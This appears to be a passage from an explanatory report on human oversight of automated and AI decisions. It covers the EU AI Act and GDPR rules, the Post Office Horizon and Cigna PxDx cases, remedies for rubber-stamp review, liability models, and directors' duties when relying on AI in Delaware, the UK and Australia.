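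The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act so that companies must take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff who work with AI, rather than ensure that those staff have a sufficient level of it. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) confirms that the stronger duty for overseers of high-risk systems remains. A retailer may therefore give its office staff a general course on chatbots, but the people overseeing its recruitment software need to be competent at that job.

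### Which systems the Act covers, and when

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (20 November 2026) gives the same dates and advises companies not to count on a further extension, because the dates don't depend on when technical standards are ready.

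Those standards would give providers an official way to show that their systems comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that only one had appeared, on how providers manage quality, so providers still have no official standard for effective human oversight.

Many systems will stay exempt even after the new dates. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the date that applies to it, the high-risk rules cover that system only once its design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the type and model, not to each copy. An employer could therefore buy recruitment software in 2030 without taking on any duties under Article 26, as long as the provider had first sold that model in November 2027 and hadn't significantly changed its design. Providers update most software often, so the number of systems that stay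 exempt will depend largely on which changes count as significant. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The list covers much of a personnel department's work. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) mentions recruitment, employee monitoring, performance evaluation, promotion, task allocation and termination. The list also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and those that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

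Having a person approve a system's decisions isn't enough to take the system off this list. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only help prepare an assessment that people make. But this exemption never applies to systems that profile people, as most software that ranks applicants or employees does.

The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include mergers. A program that recommends buying a rival evaluates a company, so the buyer's board could follow it without any duty under Article 14 or 26. Both articles would apply if the buyer then used software to choose which employees of the combined company to dismiss. The retailer's closure system compares shops, so the Act doesn't treat it as high-risk either, even though forty people may lose their jobs because of its recommendation. Article 22 of the GDPR is also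 unlikely to help them, since the system hasn't evaluated any of them.

These laws therefore protect people mainly when a system assesses them as individuals. Large corporate decisions can harm many more people even when no one is assessed individually. Company law governs some of those decisions, and financial regulators have separate rules for automated trading.

### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

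In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required officials to have discretion to override the system, and some required human input to be meaningful. He objected to all of them because they assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and he thought the evidence suggested that people cannot.

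If people can't provide the oversight that a rule requires, Green argued, the rule is worse than useless. An agency may adopt a system that it would otherwise have rejected as too unreliable, because an official will be checking it, even though the checks don't protect anybody. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green wrote that such rules "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". When the system fails, the agency and its supplier can deflect criticism of it by blaming the official.

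Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that its staff could oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public or its representatives would review this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

Green's claim about the evidence now looks too broad. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that human review can work when people are better at the task than the machine, but a rule that requires review everywhere will also require it where it makes things worse. Green's survey was also about governments. A private company has no voters to review its plans, though a board or a regulator could ask for the same evidence.

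The humanwashing charge concerns a person whose role may exist only on paper. Wilson and colleagues expect most uses of AI to fall outside the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, and think the public will learn little about what the people involved do. They also mention a proposed EU AI liability directive that would have exempted systems in which a person played a role. That exemption gave firms another reason to claim they had a human in the loop, but the European Commission has since withdrawn the proposal.

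Under the GDPR, people can ask for a copy of their personal data whether a human or a machine made the decision. Wilson and colleagues write that this right of access depends on a solely automated decision, which somewhat overstates what a person loses when a human is involved. The right to meaningful information about the logic behind a decision does depend on automation. Losing it is still serious, because a rejected applicant can demand that information if a machine alone turned him down, but may not be able to if a recruiter clicked "confirm".

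In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities warned that a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office likewise says that human input "needs to be meaningful".

After Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, it told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the court found that the staff's role had not been much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. A firm therefore can't escape the law by adding a nominal human reviewer, at least if somebody sues. In this case, drivers had to sue a large company over a process they couldn't see.

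The AI Act addresses other parts of the criticism. Its duties apply whether or not a person makes the final decision, so a company can't avoid them by adding a nominal approver. It also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in many significant company decisions, even if an employee made the decision. Providers must manage risks and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, so they can't rely on human review to make up for a bad system. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They fall on the provider or the deployer, not on the employee who missed the error, though her employer can still blame her.

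These laws leave Green's central objection mostly unanswered. Regulators can require a reviewer to have authority, training and access to the file, but she may still miss most of the system's errors. None of the laws expressly requires a company to measure how many errors she catches or how many correct decisions she wrongly changes. Article 14 provides the best basis for such a duty, because it requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". The Commission has to issue guidelines on how Articles 14 and 26 work in practice, and could use them to ask for these measurements. Otherwise, a company could meet the requirement by giving reviewers a stop button and documenting their training and their place in the organisation.

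## What must be in place for a human approval to count?

Even with training and a stop button, reviewers can't give a defensible approval unless they have reasons for the decision, enough time to review it and the authority to refuse it. Someone must also be responsible for the review process, and the people it affects must be able to appeal. If any of these conditions is not met, a decision can take effect although nobody can explain it or has to bear the consequences.

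### Five things a signature can lack

A home insurer's software might recommend refusing a claim for a flooded kitchen, and a claims handler might approve the refusal, leaving only the recommendation and her initials on file. If the customer complains, nobody can tell from the file whether the handler read the policy correctly, misread it or never opened it. A written reason would help if it named a fact and the policy term that makes the fact matter. If the reason were "the leak began in March and the cover in May", the customer could send a plumber's report that the pipe burst in June. He would have nothing specific to dispute in "declined in line with our assessment".

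The handler answers for this one refusal, but somebody also decided to treat every slow leak as older than the policy. That rule needs an owner, because the software team may think the claims department chose it, while the claims department may think it came with the software. Mao and colleagues would settle this before anyone builds the system, using a table that traces each oversight duty to the gap it should close. An insurer that has already bought its software could more simply write down who chose the cut-offs, who sets the handlers' workload and who can switch the system off.

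When handlers lack *time* for reviews, it is usually because managers divide the day's claims among the handlers they have, and that determines how long each review can take. Managers should first time a careful review, then calculate how many handlers they need.

A handler can have the *authority* to refuse on screen but not in practice. If every refusal goes to a supervisor who must clear two hundred files by Friday, the handler soon learns to stop refusing. One fix is a rule that the handler's refusal stands until a named superior overrules it in writing, which makes the superior accountable too.

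Finally, the customer needs an *appeal* to someone who can change the result and who looks at more than the system did, because an appeals officer who sees only the same score has little basis for a different decision. Appeals also help the insurer, because customers know things about their kitchens that are missing from its data.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office began installing the Horizon accounting system in its British branches in about September 1999. Postmasters ran most branches under contract, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the postmaster and often alleged theft.

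Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, sometimes showed losses that had never happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, found that employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the launch that this could happen. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew this or should have known it. Yet for practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Between 2000 and autumn 2013 it prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales based on that data, and public prosecutors did the same in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

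Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses. By June 2025, about 10,000 people were eligible for redress. According to the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*, Williams reported that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and at least 13 may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

Many people were in this loop. Auditors visited the branches, investigators interviewed the postmasters, lawyers approved the charges, and judges and juries heard the cases. They had months, and any of them could have stopped the process. But they all relied on the same figure from Horizon, so a fault in the system could go unnoticed at every stage.

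The postmasters also had to sign a declaration of their branch's accounts at the end of each trading period. Sir Peter Fraser, the High Court judge who heard their later lawsuit, found that Horizon gave them no way to record that they disputed a shortfall. They could ring a helpline, but to keep trading they had to accept the figure. Some declared that the accounts balanced when they didn't, and were then charged with false accounting for doing so.

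Complaints about false data began almost as soon as Horizon was in use. The Post Office rejected them, but it was poorly placed to judge them because it was also the alleged victim, the investigator and, in England and Wales, the prosecutor.

The law of evidence made this worse. Until April 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law. The Commission thought the rule had become impractical for large networks, and that most computer errors were either obvious at once or came from the data people typed in. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

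A defendant needs evidence to rebut the presumption, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for such material before her trial in 2010, but a jury convicted her of theft and she went to prison while pregnant.

Some presumption that computers work correctly is hard to avoid, because otherwise the prosecution would need an engineer to vouch for every till receipt and phone bill. It would be fairer to apply the presumption only after whoever relies on a system has disclosed its known faults and error logs. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. Companies could adopt the same disclosure rule themselves, since a manager who disciplines a driver over a tracking record usually presumes, without noticing, that the system worked correctly.

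The first successful route of appeal was a lawsuit by about 555 claimants, which ended in 2019 after Fraser accepted their main arguments. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and legislation quashed most of the others in 2024. Williams recommends a permanent public body to run redress schemes for people whom public bodies have wronged, so that future victims won't have to wait for one to be set up. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that in June 2026 the government still couldn't promise to settle every claim within the year.

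### Cigna's batches of refusals

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent too little time reviewing refusals before signing them, if the accusations against the company are true. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a process called PxDx, which compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and picks out pairs that Cigna doesn't cover. A company doctor then signed the refusals in batches. Citing internal documents, ProPublica wrote that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

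That comes to about 100 hours of work. At six minutes per file, the reviews would have taken 30,000 hours, the work of nearly a hundred doctors working full time for the two months. ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal against one type of refusal.

Cigna replied that PxDx helps it pay doctors faster by sorting claims for low-cost tests and procedures, and that the sorting never stops anyone from getting care because it happens afterwards. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" in court and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works. In its formal answer to one lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied breaking benefits law. It also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but that label hardly matters, because a list of forbidden pairs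 can decide a claim as firmly as a learning model can.

A better defence of signing in batches is that if a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who opens the file has nothing to judge. The real decision was to put that test and diagnosis on the list, and Cigna could say that careful doctors made it. But then Cigna shouldn't promise that a doctor will judge whether each treatment was necessary. The plaintiffs say Cigna promised this in its policies, and they also rely on a Californian rule that a competent licensed physician must make such refusals.

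The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case against Cigna proceed. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits but allowed them to try again, Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. Some plaintiffs could proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to patients and competed unfairly. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) links that ruling to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

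Three plaintiffs could not bring the claims about PxDx because Cigna had apparently never used it on their bills. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that their files had none, and the plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, received a letter indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claims, but says he learned what Cigna was doing only from ProPublica. A patient can hardly appeal over the lack of human review if he thinks someone opened his file.

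No court has yet decided whether the 1.2-second figure is right. In August 2026, lawyers for the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (Morbey and Nicholson, 2026), which would give the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of other patients. By the time of that filing, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027, and a similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

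### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a general account of what an overseer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person achieves it if and only if she meets four conditions:

1. *Causal power*: she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
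2. *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
3. *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or so bored that her mind can't help wandering, doesn't have this.
4. *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

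As the plaintiffs describe them, the Cigna doctors had causal power, since they could have declined to sign, but no epistemic access to the patients, because they never opened the files. A postmaster facing a false shortfall had neither, however much she wanted to get the accounts right.

Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as the conditions for moral responsibility, so for them an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An employer that gives a reviewer too little time to catch errors therefore has no grounds to blame her for missing one. If it blames her anyway, it puts her in a moral crumple zone.

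The conditions don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave this open on purpose, because a factory robot and an admissions system need different things. This makes the definition hard to test, since whenever a reviewer misses an error, somebody can say that her epistemic access was insufficient. The definition works better for finding out what went wrong, and keeping intentions separate from power helps with that. Suppose a handler loses part of her bonus each time she refuses a recommendation. She still has the power to refuse, because her refusal button works and Sterz and colleagues wouldn't call an option unreal just because it is unattractive. But the penalty makes her less willing to press the button, so better training won't help.

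All four conditions describe the overseer. A company also needs someone responsible for the rule she applies and a way for customers to appeal, because she could meet all four conditions even if the company had neither.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

*Judging before seeing the output.* A reviewer who has seen a high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues therefore suggest showing her the output only after she has reached her own judgement. They cite an experiment in which making people think about a case first partly reduced such effects, though people liked the system less. The Nvidia experiment is a reason for caution, because executives in it made their own forecasts first and still changed them for the worse after consulting ChatGPT. Recording the first judgement at least lets a company check later whether the machine improved it. But this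 takes as much work as deciding without a machine, so most companies could do it only for a sample of cases or for very large ones.

*Written reasons.* The case for requiring written reasons rests mostly on argument. Sterz and colleagues expect a duty to explain to make overseers more attentive. But they see a risk that if only overrides require a report, a reviewer who doubts an output but can't say exactly why will let it through. Companies often have such a rule because they see overrides as the exceptions that need explaining. Requiring a line of explanation for approvals too would remove this bias toward approving. It wouldn't guarantee accurate reasons, since pilots in the simulator remembered warning signs that had never appeared.

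Planting errors for reviewers to find has the best support, much of it from research on baggage screening. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People seem more likely to miss what they rarely see, which is a problem for anyone reviewing a system that rarely makes mistakes. Partly for this reason, airports insert pictures of fictitious weapons among the real bags and tell the screener afterwards. Sterz and colleagues also cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later.

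A company needs many planted errors to learn much about one reviewer. If she catches 8 out of 10, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. A company also can't plant errors it hasn't thought of. Managers who believed that Horizon's figures were always right wouldn't have planted a false shortfall.

*Caps on caseload.* Nobody can review a file in 1.2 seconds, but there's little evidence about how much a given cap would help. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the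 AI tended to get wrong. These findings are opinions from workshops, not counts of errors caught.

Still, they fit with another idea Sterz and colleagues describe. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with, say, 95% probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this made decisions more accurate. A cap works best with a method like this for choosing which cases people see. But the method fails when the system is confidently wrong, so people should also review a few cases chosen at random.

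A low override rate may mean that the system is good or that the reviewer isn't paying attention. The rate is more informative when several reviewers are randomly assigned similar cases. If five handlers each refuse between 4% and 6% of recommendations and a sixth refuses none in a year, a manager should watch the sixth work for a morning. The manager shouldn't set a target rate, because handlers would refuse recommendations just to meet it.

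### A named senior person

Britain has tried to make it clear who is responsible for decisions in financial firms. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers could escape blame by pointing to collective decisions. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required each senior manager at a bank to have a written statement of what he or she is responsible for. The regime later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager if they prove that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

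In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new platform built by a sister company, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had relied on the sister company's assurances that the platform was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the bank's two regulators, found that he hadn't done enough to check those assurances, and fined him £81,620 in April 2023. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

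Penalties of this kind have been rare. In the best-known early case, regulators fined Barclays chief executive Jes Staley £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, which was his own misconduct rather than a failure to supervise a system. The small number of cases doesn't prove that the regime has failed, since managers may have become more careful. In the Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of surveyed firms said the regime had improved individual behaviour, though firms have an incentive to report improvement to their regulator.

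Abarca's case suggests how holding a named person accountable helps. He had to ask the supplier for better evidence that the software was ready, though he didn't have to understand every line of it. He was also senior enough to delay the move if he didn't get that evidence, which a claims handler can't do. The regime therefore places the duty on someone who could change the arrangement, although the result took five years, which is slow.

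### Penalties for the person who approves

Fining the reviewer as well gives her a reason to look harder, but it may also encourage her to choose whichever answer is safer for her.

Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that a recommendation is wrong. Suppose she pays a penalty *A* if she approves a wrong one and *B* if she rejects a right one. Approving then costs her *pA* on average, and rejecting costs her (1 − *p*)*B*. If she only wants to avoid penalties, she rejects when

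*p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*)

Approving a wrong recommendation still costs the company *W*, and overturning a right one costs it *R*, so the company wants the reviewer to reject when *p* > *R* / (*W* + *R*). Her threshold matches the company's only if *A* / *B* = *W* / *R*.

In the earlier payments example, a missed fraud costs £50,000 and holding up an honest payment costs £200, so the company wants the reviewer to hold any payment with more than a 0.4% chance of being fraudulent. If her manager punishes her for every fraud she lets through and never for a delay, *B* is zero and she'll hold everything. If nobody traces frauds back to her, but each payment she holds brings an angry call and a form to fill in, *A* is zero and she'll approve everything. This second pattern, called defensive approval, is probably the more common one where reviewers can excuse a mistake by pointing to the machine's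 recommendation.

Doubling both penalties leaves the dividing line where it was but gives her twice as much reason to find out which side of it a payment falls on. In theory, then, penalties could make her more careful without biasing her decisions, but in practice a company seldom sees both kinds of mistake. A lender, for example, finds out about the bad borrowers it accepted but hardly ever about the good ones it turned away.

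The evidence that penalties make people more careful is weak. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect of accountability on pilots, and Sterz and colleagues only hypothesise that a sense of accountability helps. In the Horizon case, postmasters had a strong incentive to catch errors but no means of doing so. They stood to lose their savings, businesses and liberty if the accounts were wrong. Since they couldn't see the fault, many paid the supposed shortfall themselves, which hid the fault further.

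### Making the organisation pay, whoever signed

The alternative is to hold the company liable for a wrong decision no matter who approved it. Many countries already make employers pay for harm their employees do in the course of their work. The company sets the caseload, chooses the software and decides whether refusing to approve a decision will hurt a reviewer's career, so it can respond to the threat of liability in ways that a reviewer can't. It also usually has more money than the reviewer to pay damages.

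But a sum equal to the loss may be too small an incentive, because victims can't prove every failure. Bauer's formal model of contracts between firms, published in September 2026, starts from this problem. In the model, a provider sells expert work produced by an AI system and promises that it keeps people who can step in when the AI fails. The client can't tell from the work whether those people exist or have kept their skills. The provider can make the promise credible by agreeing to pay, if the work fails, a sum so large that only a provider with capable people would agree to it.

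If the work is worth *v* and the client can prove a failure with probability *θ*, the payment for a proven failure must be at least *v*/*θ* to cover the client's losses on average. If the client can prove 85% of failures, the payment must be at least about 1.18 times the value of the work. Bauer assumes that *θ* falls when the provider checks the work with the same AI model that wrote it, because the writer and checker then share blind spots. If this halves *θ*, the minimum payment rises to about 2.35 times the value. But courts often refuse to enforce a payment much larger than the loss.

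The model makes three assumptions about the courts:

- A court enforces such a clause in full if it accepts that keeping capable people is a legitimate interest, and otherwise awards only the actual loss.
- It accepts that interest only if clauses of this kind would really distinguish capable providers from the rest, given what firms expect courts to enforce.
- Cases differ in how large a payment this takes, and it is always more than the loss.

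The outcome then depends on what firms expect courts to award. If they expect only the loss, the clauses don't distinguish anyone, so courts see no interest to protect and award only the loss. With Bauer's figures for England, expectations below 1.77 times the loss fall to the loss itself, while those above it rise to four times the loss. Insurers can affect which happens, because nobody values a promise that the provider can't afford to keep. If a provider's means fell to one and a half times the value of the work for three periods, expectations would drop below 1.77 times the loss and stay there even after insurance returned. If the fall lasted only one period, expectations would recover.

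Bauer chose the figures from legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and he knows of no court that has accepted such an interest. He also discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy. The model doesn't include an individual approver, so it can't show whether fining one would help. It does support the narrower point that compensation alone gives a company too little reason to maintain real oversight when failures are hard to prove, as failures of oversight usually are. Regulators' fines and record-keeping duties could provide some of the missing incentive.

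Horizon also illustrates another weakness of organisational liability. The state owns the Post Office, so taxpayers have paid for most of the redress. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee quoted by LBC complained that Fujitsu had still not said how much it would contribute, or when. Holding individuals to account has been even slower. That month Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reported that Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former general counsel, faced disciplinary proceedings for failing to give oral evidence to the inquiry. The police investigation was still under way, seventeen years after the magazine first wrote about the postmasters.

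Both kinds of liability are therefore useful, as long as each falls on someone who could have acted differently. The home insurer should pay the customer with the flooded kitchen whether or not its handler was careless. Her manager can fairly discipline her if she had ten minutes for the file and initialled it without opening it, but if she had only nine seconds, the executive who set the workload should have to explain instead.

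## How far may company directors rely on a machine?

The executive who sets a claims handler's workload answers to the company's board of directors. Directors can't read every claim, or even every report, so company law lets them delegate work and take advice. Software now does some of that work and gives some of that advice. In *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture he gave as Chief Justice of New South Wales, Bell (2026) cites a British survey from 2025. In that survey, 62.5% of business leaders used AI in their work, about half of them only sometimes.

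Under most company laws, directors may delegate tasks and rely on advisers, but they have to supervise, and the board has to make its own decisions on matters reserved to it. In return, courts don't ask whether a decision was wise if the directors made it honestly and with enough information. This is called the *business judgment rule*. It exists partly because a judge who knows that an investment failed will easily think the directors should have seen it coming, and partly because shareholders generally want directors to take some risks.

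Suppose the retailer's system recommends closing all sixty of its northern shops and serving those customers online. The directors agree after twenty minutes, the customers go to a rival, and the company loses £80 million. The directors owe their duties to the company, so it can sue them, and in some cases its shareholders can sue on its behalf. However little thought the directors gave the decision, the staff of the sixty shops can't sue them for it.

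### Delaware: is software a person?

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law puts a company's business under the management or direction of its board, and Section 141 also requires every director to be a natural person. Section 141(e) "fully" protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on "any other person" if the company chose that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the person's professional or expert competence.

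Langenbucher (2024) explains in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* that software could be either a tool or an adviser under these rules. If it is a tool, like a spreadsheet, the decision is clearly the directors' own, but they must ensure that the software meets the market's standard and that people use it properly. If it is an adviser, the directors might claim the protection of section 141(e), though that section refers to persons.

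Langenbucher thinks neither comparison fits, because directors can question a human expert. She imagines a board that uses an AI system to forecast the price of the company's shares in an initial public offering. The system might base its forecast on the chief executive's looks or the number of coffee shops around the stock exchange. A human analyst who did that would have to explain why coffee shops matter. The AI system's output may not show that it used them, and even with a list of its variables, the directors wouldn't know whether the pattern will hold next year.

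In practice, an employee usually presents the system's output. If the retailer's head of strategy writes a board paper recommending the northern closures, the directors can say that they relied on her, a person, rather than on the software. Delaware's courts don't seem to have decided whether this argument holds when the directors know that she copied the recommendation from the software.

The shareholders would struggle to win damages in any case, because they would have to prove gross negligence to overcome the presumption that the directors informed themselves. Delaware also lets a company's charter exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have such a clause.

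The exemption doesn't cover bad faith, which is why the duty to supervise matters. In *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients, a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting legal violations to them. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice-cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

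Such claims rarely succeed, since shareholders must show that the directors made no real effort or knowingly ignored warnings. But a board that buys recruitment software and never asks for a report on whether it discriminates risks liability that no charter can remove. Software can also help with monitoring. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, mention systems that predict where employees are likely to break the rules.

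### The United Kingdom: independent judgment

Section 173 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to "exercise independent judgment". Section 174 requires the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the same role, and more from a director who knows more. A former data scientist on the retailer's board would therefore have to use what she knows about forecasting models, while a colleague who knows nothing about them would still have to meet the ordinary standard.

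The Act contains no business judgment rule, but Helleringer and Möslein note that rules of procedure and evidence have much the same effect, because they make it hard to win a claim over a commercial decision.

A director can take advice and still judge independently, as long as the adviser doesn't make the decision. In *Madoff Securities v Raven* (2013), an English judge said a director breaches his duty if he lets a dominant colleague "bamboozle" him into abandoning his responsibilities altogether. Bell thinks the confident tone of AI systems could have the same effect on a board.

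Delegation has a similar limit. In 1995 Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, ran up losses that destroyed Barings, a London bank whose managers hadn't understood how he seemed to make so much money. The judge who later disqualified three of the bank's former directors held that directors may trust the people below them to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise the tasks they delegate. The retailer's directors would be in a similar position if, because profits were up, they let the system close shops for three years without anyone on the board knowing what it measured.

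British directors must also have regard to the interests of employees, the community and others when they promote the company's success. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) argues that a board may fail in this duty if it relies on a system that accounts only for shareholder returns. The retailer's directors could still use such a system, but they would themselves have to discuss the staff and the towns.

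### Australia: three protections and one missing person

In a lecture, which has no binding legal force, Bell examines Australia's Corporations Act in more detail. He is a sitting judge and declined to answer most of the questions he raised because they might come before him in court.

Directors can delegate their powers to a committee, another director, an employee or "any other person". Software isn't a person, so they can't delegate to it. They could delegate the northern closures to the head of strategy, who then uses the software. Under section 190, they remain responsible for what she does unless they believed, on reasonable grounds, that she would respect the duties of a director and, after any inquiry that the circumstances called for, that she was reliable and competent.

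Bell asks whether "competent" here means good at planning closures, good at using AI, or both. He also asks what happens if she simply passes the task to the software. A court might decide that the board had in substance delegated to a machine, in which case section 190 wouldn't protect the board.

Under section 189, a court presumes that directors relied on advice reasonably if it came from a suitable employee, professional adviser, fellow director or committee, and if they relied on it in good faith after making an "independent assessment" of it. Bell reads this as requiring a human adviser, whose competence may have to include the responsible use of AI. He doubts that directors can independently assess an answer when they know neither the data nor the reasoning behind it.

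The business judgment rule in section 180(2) protects directors who decide in good faith and for a proper purpose, have no material personal interest in the matter, inform themselves as far as they reasonably think appropriate, and rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. Bell finds it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation could use this defence. Australian courts have required a conscious decision and a belief that rests on some arguable reasoning, even if it is unconvincing.

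That standard is low, and a director might meet it without examining the recommendation. "This system was right about 95 of its last 100 closures, so I'll follow it" is an arguable line of reasoning. It concerns the system's reliability instead of the merits of closing these shops, but people reason the same way when they follow a good doctor's advice. However, boards seldom have such a record. The retailer may have closed a hundred single shops, but it has never closed a whole region, so its system's past results are weak evidence of how reliable it is here.

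Directors must attend to some matters themselves, even when they have excellent advisers. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that listed well over a billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on their managers and auditors, but the judge held that they should have read and understood the accounts themselves. Relying on software would probably not have excused them either.

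In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), a case about the casino company Star Entertainment, Justice Michael Lee became the first Australian judge to comment on directors' use of AI. He thought boards should adopt formal policies on it instead of quietly tolerating informal use. Bell agrees, and suggests that managers should tell the board when they have used AI in a paper, how they checked the result and whether they consider it reliable. In April 2026, Bell's staff found no mention of generative AI in the published board charters of the 21 largest listed Australian companies.

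### What it takes to own a decision

Directors can hardly use modern AI at all if they have to understand everything they rely on. Some scholars believe that a board gives up its authority when it uses a *black box*, a system whose workings nobody can explain. Langenbucher (2025) rejects this view in *Ownership and Trust*. Directors already use satellite navigation and search engines they couldn't explain, and nobody thinks they have given up their authority, because each contributes only one element to a decision.

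In her view, a board abdicates if it commits itself to following a system whatever it recommends, even an explainable one, because the board has given up its discretion. Short of that, the directors can treat a prediction as a *known unknown*, a figure that they know may be wrong. Her example is a drug company whose board is considering research based on protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. The directors need to know how reliable the predictions are and what it costs to test them, so that they can compare the possible profit with the possible loss, but they don't need to know how AlphaFold made the predictions.

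But directors may take that risk only in matters that the law leaves to them. Langenbucher contrasts the drug company with a bank that wants to use a black box to decide on loans. The bank has programmed the system to ignore sex and religion, but the system might still use first names or Saturday activities as substitutes. The directors can't simply weigh the profit against the likely cost of lawsuits, because obeying discrimination law isn't a business judgment. A court might decide that excluding sex and religion was enough, or it might forbid the black box altogether.

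She combines the two ideas in a grid. Courts look more closely at a decision when the directors had less discretion or relied more on others.

| | Little reliance on others | Heavy reliance on others |
|---|---|---|
| Wide discretion, as in choosing a strategy | Lightest review | Closer review |
| Little discretion, as in obeying discrimination law | Closer review | Strictest review |

A single board decision can fall into several categories. The retailer's choice to sell more online is strategic, but it also raises the legal question of whether the retailer may break sixty leases.

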